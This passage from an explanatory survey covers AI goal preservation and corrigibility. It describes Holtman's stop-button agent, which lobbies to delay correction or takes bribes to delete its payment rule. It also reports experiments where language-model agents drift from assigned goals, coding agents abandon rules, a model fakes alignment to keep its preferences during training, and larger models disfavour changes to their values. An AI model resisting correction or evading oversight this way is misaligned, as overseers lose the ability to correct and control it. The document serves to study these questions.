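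The added layers don't change the model's answers, so someone who recognised those layers could presumably multiply them back into their neighbours. Someone who didn't recognise them could train a new model to imitate the old one's answers. Even if nobody could change the weights, the model could still learn from its input, as the filtered models did from their passages. To stop a system from learning altogether, its makers would also have to control what it read, what notes it kept and what successors it could build.

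### A fixed goal that includes a stop button

A realistic agent would resist its makers' attempts to correct its goal. Corrigibility is a readiness to accept such corrections. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tries to combine corrigibility with goal preservation by making the agent's response to correction part of the goal it preserves.

In his simulations, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car earns 1. After six steps, the people decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button, after which each petrol car earns −2. The agent can also build only nine cars in a step and use the remaining capacity to delay the press by lobbying. An ordinary agent always lobbied when it could. When each lobbying step delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people never got to press the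 button.

Holtman removes the incentive with a single payment of points at the moment of the press:

payment = V(old goal) − V(new goal).

V(old goal) is what the agent could have expected to earn if it had carried on as before, and V(new goal) is what it can expect to earn from then on. Suppose the factory runs forever and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Ten petrol cars a step are worth 20/0.1 = 200 in total, and ten electric cars are worth 10/0.1 = 100. The payment is 100, so if the button is pressed, the agent gets 100 + 100 = 200, the same as if it isn't. The agent therefore has no reason to hurry or delay the press. Once it has received the payment, it can't change the amount, so it earns the most by building electric cars. In the simulations, the agent stopped lobbying no matter how effective lobbying was.

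Like other realistic agents, this one protects its goal, which now includes the payment. So an agent can preserve its goal and still accept correction, like the machine that grows tomatoes but switches to beans when the family asks.

The agent lost its original goal in two of Holtman's imagined worlds. In one, an unstoppable weasel chewed through the agent's wiring and scrambled its goal, which no design could prevent. In the other, a cat offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the payment rule. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its altered successor went back to lobbying. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the goal, and the agent held out until the cat offered 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty might lead the agent to spend a fortune protecting itself from meteorites, or to hand over cars to anyone who made even an implausible threat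 to alter its goal.

The payment also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, just before the press, it stopped work to build a better petrol line that it never used. In another, it let itself lose the ability to make electric cars because keeping it would have meant making one fewer petrol car. Holtman fixed the second problem by adding a large penalty for losing the ability to do a minimum amount of useful work after the press.

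Physical protection matters too, because the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced production by even 1%, but not if doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman suggests requiring a regular message of permission, signed with a secret digital key, from a control centre that people run. If the messages stopped, the agent would treat that as a press of the button. To keep its old goal, it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre, and guards and institutions could make an attack take a lot of resources.

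Holtman proves that the design works in a large class of worlds, but only where the agent's best options always include one that leaves its goal intact. The cat's world doesn't meet this condition. His simulated agent also predicts its world perfectly, and its makers wrote in advance the goal it switches to when the button is pressed. The agent would also protect any mistake they made in that goal or in the rule for who may press the button. A simple second goal, such as shutting down safely, leaves less room for mistakes, although even "shutting down" is hard to define for an agent that has built other agents.

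### Whether permanence would be good

The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that he might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability. A society that locked in its values while it still accepted slavery could have made that far worse mistake permanent. Anyone who thinks some of today's moral beliefs may also be wrong has the same reason to oppose locking in present values.

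Some achievements, however, seem worth protecting permanently. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights, and note that many groups would want a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some stability may even be necessary to keep change possible, because without it someone with worse values might eventually lock those values in. The makers of an AI with a good goal have a similar reason to keep its goal from drifting and to stop people from retraining it to do harm.

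Whether people should fix an AI's goal permanently depends on how sure they are that it is right, how likely they would be to correct a wrong goal later, and how likely they would be to lose a right one. Suppose they are 90% sure the goal is right. If they fix it permanently, the AI has a 90% chance of having the right goal in the long run. Suppose that if they left it open to correction, they would eventually correct a wrong goal with probability 0.8, but lose a right one through drift or misuse with probability 0.05. The chance of ending up with the right goal would then be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 93.5%, so they should leave it open. If the chance of losing a right goal were 0.15, the total would fall to 84.5% and they should fix it. Better protection against misuse therefore strengthens the case for leaving a goal open, as long as it doesn't also block legitimate correction.

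Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that the best institution would resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Holtman's button is a small version of this. Someone would still have to decide who may vote and what counts as reflection, and a mistake there could be as hard to correct as a mistake in the goal. Constantly testing and resetting AIs to keep them loyal might also be cruel if they can suffer.

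### Lock-in that nobody chose

Leaving a goal open to correction helps only if people can still notice that it is wrong. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken this ability without anyone intending it. A language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them to other users, who take them for independent evidence and hold them more strongly. The model then learns these strengthened opinions.

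In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate a number. Each person keeps making measurements, which contain random errors, and also consults the AI. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. Everyone eventually finds the right answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

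and nobody does if it is greater than 1. The left-hand side is how much a belief's influence grows each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. If it is 1.1, an early measurement will count more than 100 times as much as a new one after 50 round trips, so new evidence can no longer correct an early error. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from other sources work against lock-in.

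They also simulated 100 people and an AI authority, using the language model GPT-4.1-Nano for every part. The simulated people began with opinions from an internet forum on four controversial topics, and repeatedly consulted the authority, which based its view on theirs. On every topic, their opinions ended up close together near one end of the range. But 100 people simulated by one model may come to agree more readily than real people would.

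The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 ChatGPT conversations over a year and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and allowed for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

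Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety fell when versions changed. A loss of variety is also a much weaker result than lock-in, since people can talk about fewer ideas and still change their minds. Qiu's team suggests a more direct test, which would use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users and track how their beliefs change.

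## What experiments show about goals in current AI systems

To make an AI's goal permanent, or to notice that it needs correcting, people have to know what the goal is. The garden machine's designers specified its goal in kilograms of tomatoes. Developers of language models can't look up a goal this way, because training only adjusts a model's weights until its answers score well, and nobody knows how to read the model's goals, if it has any, from those weights. Researchers have to infer them from the model's behavior, its stated preferences and patterns in its internal activity, which can suggest different goals.

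### What counts as a model's goal

The same behaviour can fit several goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simple grid world that had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach its target. The agent succeeded every time, as an agent that wanted only the target would. But when the researchers removed the door, the now useless key still affected the agent's behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which tests agents on seven simulated computer tasks, records only what they do. It treats their written reasoning as fallible evidence of their goals.

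Asking a model what it prefers may not reveal how it will act. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues that found a substantial gap between the values language models state and the actions they choose.

A language model may also have no single final goal. The same model can answer a customer's complaint, write a villain's speech and check a tax return. A developer can change its task by rewriting a few lines of the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. What stays the same across tasks might be a general tendency to follow instructions, or a loose collection of preferences like a person's.

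Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat a model as having a goal because this helps to predict its behaviour, and make no claim about what happens inside it. This approach is enough to measure whether a model keeps to its instructions, but not to show that it has a goal of its own that would outlast those instructions.

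### Whether a goal could survive training

In the agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, the utility function is a separate part, so an agent can keep it while replacing everything else. A trained network has no obvious equivalent, because its knowledge and whatever goals it has are stored in the same weights, and training can change any weight that affects the score. Carlsmith contrasts a "clean" arrangement, in which goals and skills are easy to separate, with a messy one, in which tastes, impulses and habits of attention are partly goals and partly skills. For example, a gardener who learns to spot the first signs of blight gains a skill, but she may also come to hate blight.

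In his report on scheming AIs, Carlsmith uses this contrast to examine the "goal-guarding hypothesis". The hypothesis is that if an AI tries to do well in training because it expects this to serve some other goal later, training will leave that other goal roughly as it was. In the strict version, the goal stops changing altogether, because the AI already aims at whatever training rewards and only its skill can improve. In the looser version, the goal keeps changing, but too little to defeat the AI's purpose.

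Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills are strictly separate. He imagines an altruist with no interest in bricks who agrees to stack them in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. The whole time, a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. If goals and skills were separate, he would emerge as the same altruist, only much better at stacking bricks. Carlsmith thinks he might well learn to love good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at bad work, and it is unclear whether he would still want to give the money away.

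Another difficulty, which Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith, arises even if goals and skills are separate. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would do equally well in training, each because doing well serves its later plans. Training then favours neither goal, so an AI could start out wanting paperclips and end up wanting staples.

The looser version is harder to dismiss, because an AI might tolerate a small change to its goal. In Carlsmith's example, training turns a paperclip maximiser into an AI that wants only blue paperclips. If the paint used up a tenth of its resources, the new AI would still make nine-tenths as many paperclips as the original. The original AI would much prefer that to no paperclips. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be in practice.

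The answer matters for Salib's argument that AIs would avoid improving themselves, because if the strict version were true, a network could accept further training without risking its goal, as long as it tried to do what the training rewarded.

### Keeping to a goal during use

Most experiments so far test the simpler question of whether a model with frozen weights keeps to a goal from its system prompt. Arike and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. During the simulation, the models received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns. None of these messages directly told a model to change its goal.

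The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. Let b be the share of its budget that the model puts into the right stocks without pressure, and e the share under pressure. The drift score is

b − e,

or 0 if e is larger. A model that puts 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it has a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 different random selections of events.

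When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions later, and recognise when to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, it never put new money into the wrong stocks, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Most models were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

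To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless padding of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions couldn't explain much of it. They also filled the earlier part of the record with examples of the model replying in random text, and drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the models were partly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

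Newer models drifted much less on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same trading simulation. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps of pressure.

But they often failed to resist drift when they took over from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, then had the model continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a longer test that also involved a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

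Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the models to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect the models drifted less because sorting a queue was easier than managing a fund, but they may also have been biased toward one of the goals.

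A model can also keep a goal when it should change it. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may not have detected the new instructions, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions, so the result doesn't show that they valued profit for its own sake. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The version of Claude that reasons before answering also did so in most runs.

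Models may drift further from an assigned goal when the competing goal matches values from their training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow over 12 programming requests, with ten runs in each condition. Some rules favoured efficiency or convenience over security, such as an instruction to write passwords directly into the code. The agents then encountered code comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule that favoured efficiency over security, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency.

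Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon a rule more readily when it conflicts with values they hold strongly. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Some comments claimed to come from security reviewers or legal staff, so an agent could have taken them for newer instructions from the same organisation. Unlike the other two models, Grok Code Fast 1 showed its clearest drift away from privacy.

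The word "drift" also covers different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates cases where the goal is missing from the text the model can still see from cases where the goal is there but the model applies it to the wrong thing. A garden machine could lose the line in its diary that mentions tomatoes, or it could read the line and water the wrong bed. Neither mistake means that its goal has changed. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) studies another problem. It puts agents under sustained pressure when their instructions don't specify a goal at all, and attributes their compliance to how organisations deploy them rather than to the model's capability.

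### Personas that can change

Other researchers have studied how long models keep to a character. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people with particular values in repeated conversations. On the stricter measure, values shifted in 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B. But the range of values across the simulated population was still badly distorted, so a model can consistently play a role that it got wrong from the start. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares models' style after a long coding session with their style after filler text. Even among Anthropic's models, the gap in drift between the two conditions ranged from −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

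*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed description of its original values and goals, and a second copy that it could edit when it reflected. It reflected once it had gathered enough important memories. In 40-step runs, five characters edited their descriptions when the threshold for reflection was low, two when it was twice as high, and one when it was higher still.

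In a larger set of nine runs, the characters added 111 moral rules, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One character resolved not to describe its inaction as strategy. This seems to resemble Müller and Cannon's claim that intelligent agents reflect on their goals and revise them, but the prompt may have suggested to each character that it should change, because it showed the character both of its self-descriptions and asked whether it had changed. Ng and colleagues also note that the new rules could come from the model's earlier training, and that a change in self-description doesn't show a change in behaviour.

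Experiments on whether agents keep their goals during use give modest support to the view that more capable agents do so better. But the agents in these experiments got their goals from prompts. A model that pursues profit until its prompt changes and then cuts emissions may have had one lasting goal of following its instructions. Better results may also reflect a better understanding of the task rather than a tendency to protect a goal.

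These experiments provide less evidence about far more capable systems. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare future models because it is too simple. Runs of a few dozen steps also can't show whether a goal would last for years. Omohundro's prediction is about agents that compare two goals and choose one. A model that drifts by copying its earlier behaviour hasn't done this, so its drift isn't evidence against the prediction.

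### Changes through further training

None of those tests changed the models' weights. Further training can change a model much more, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents that learn from their own experience can become less safe, in some cases just by adding to their memory.

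Developers can also change a model's preferences on purpose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) modified a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training examples.

These results support Salib's claim that training puts a network's goals at risk, and they fit Carlsmith's suspicion that goals and skills are hard to separate. They give less support to Totschnig's view that understanding changes goals, because training on examples changed the models directly, without the models first finding a reason to reject their old values. The insecure-code result may not involve a change of goal, since a model that has learned to write like a careless or malicious programmer might keep playing that character in other conversations.

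A system that could foresee the effects of training might respond differently. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that a language model sometimes acted to keep its preferences from changing during training, without being told to. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour in 25 models and found it in only five. Some current models therefore sometimes behave as the argument for goal preservation predicts, but not all capable models do.

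### Whether capable models have more coherent preferences

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove inconsistent preferences, like the ones that keep the agent driving in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a similar trend across 23 language models of different sizes. They repeatedly asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property.

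They then looked for a utility function that could explain each model's answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

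Such a function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models had circular preferences among less than 1% of all sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would have them among a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, and these estimates were more accurate for larger models. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

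This is some of the best evidence that models become more like the agents in Omohundro's argument as they become more capable. But the models were answering questions about imaginary outcomes, and their answers had no consequences. In a project co-supervised by Salib, Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors.

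Wang and colleagues again found that circular preferences became rarer and preferences stronger as capability increased. When the work was tedious, the models chose the shorter job more often, and this effect was stronger in more capable models. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. What developers reward doesn't easily explain some of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. However, the order of the options also strongly influenced several models' choices, and the researchers had to correct for this. Yamin and colleagues, who studied similar choices at about the same time, found only moderate consistency.

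A model's ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what it does elsewhere, even if the ranking is consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of different animals or adopting different policies. The rankings were very consistent and predicted about 94% of the models' further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

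| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better for an outcome they ranked high than for one they ranked low. The other changes did affect quality, so the judges could detect better work and the models could produce it. The models may not have believed the sponsor would pay, though the harmful outcomes still affected their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of stated preferences is not evidence that those preferences motivate a model in other situations.

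A model's rankings can also be more consistent than its judgements of amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what other people would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, it should also estimate that receiving $4 would make her indifferent to swapping the mug for the pen. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so the results don't directly show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent.

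Coherent preferences could still change easily, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models ranked futures in which their preferences had changed. For example, if a model preferred a parrot to a kayak, they added an outcome in which it would later prefer the kayak. They measured whether models gave lower ratings to changes that would reverse their stronger preferences. Larger models were less accepting of such changes.

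We would expect this pattern if more capable agents increasingly wanted to keep their goals, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. A larger model could also give such answers because it has learned more accurately how people talk about losing values they care about, and the competition experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would act on them. The existing models being compared differ in training as well as size, so we would need to know which of those differences caused the trend before extending it to a superintelligence.
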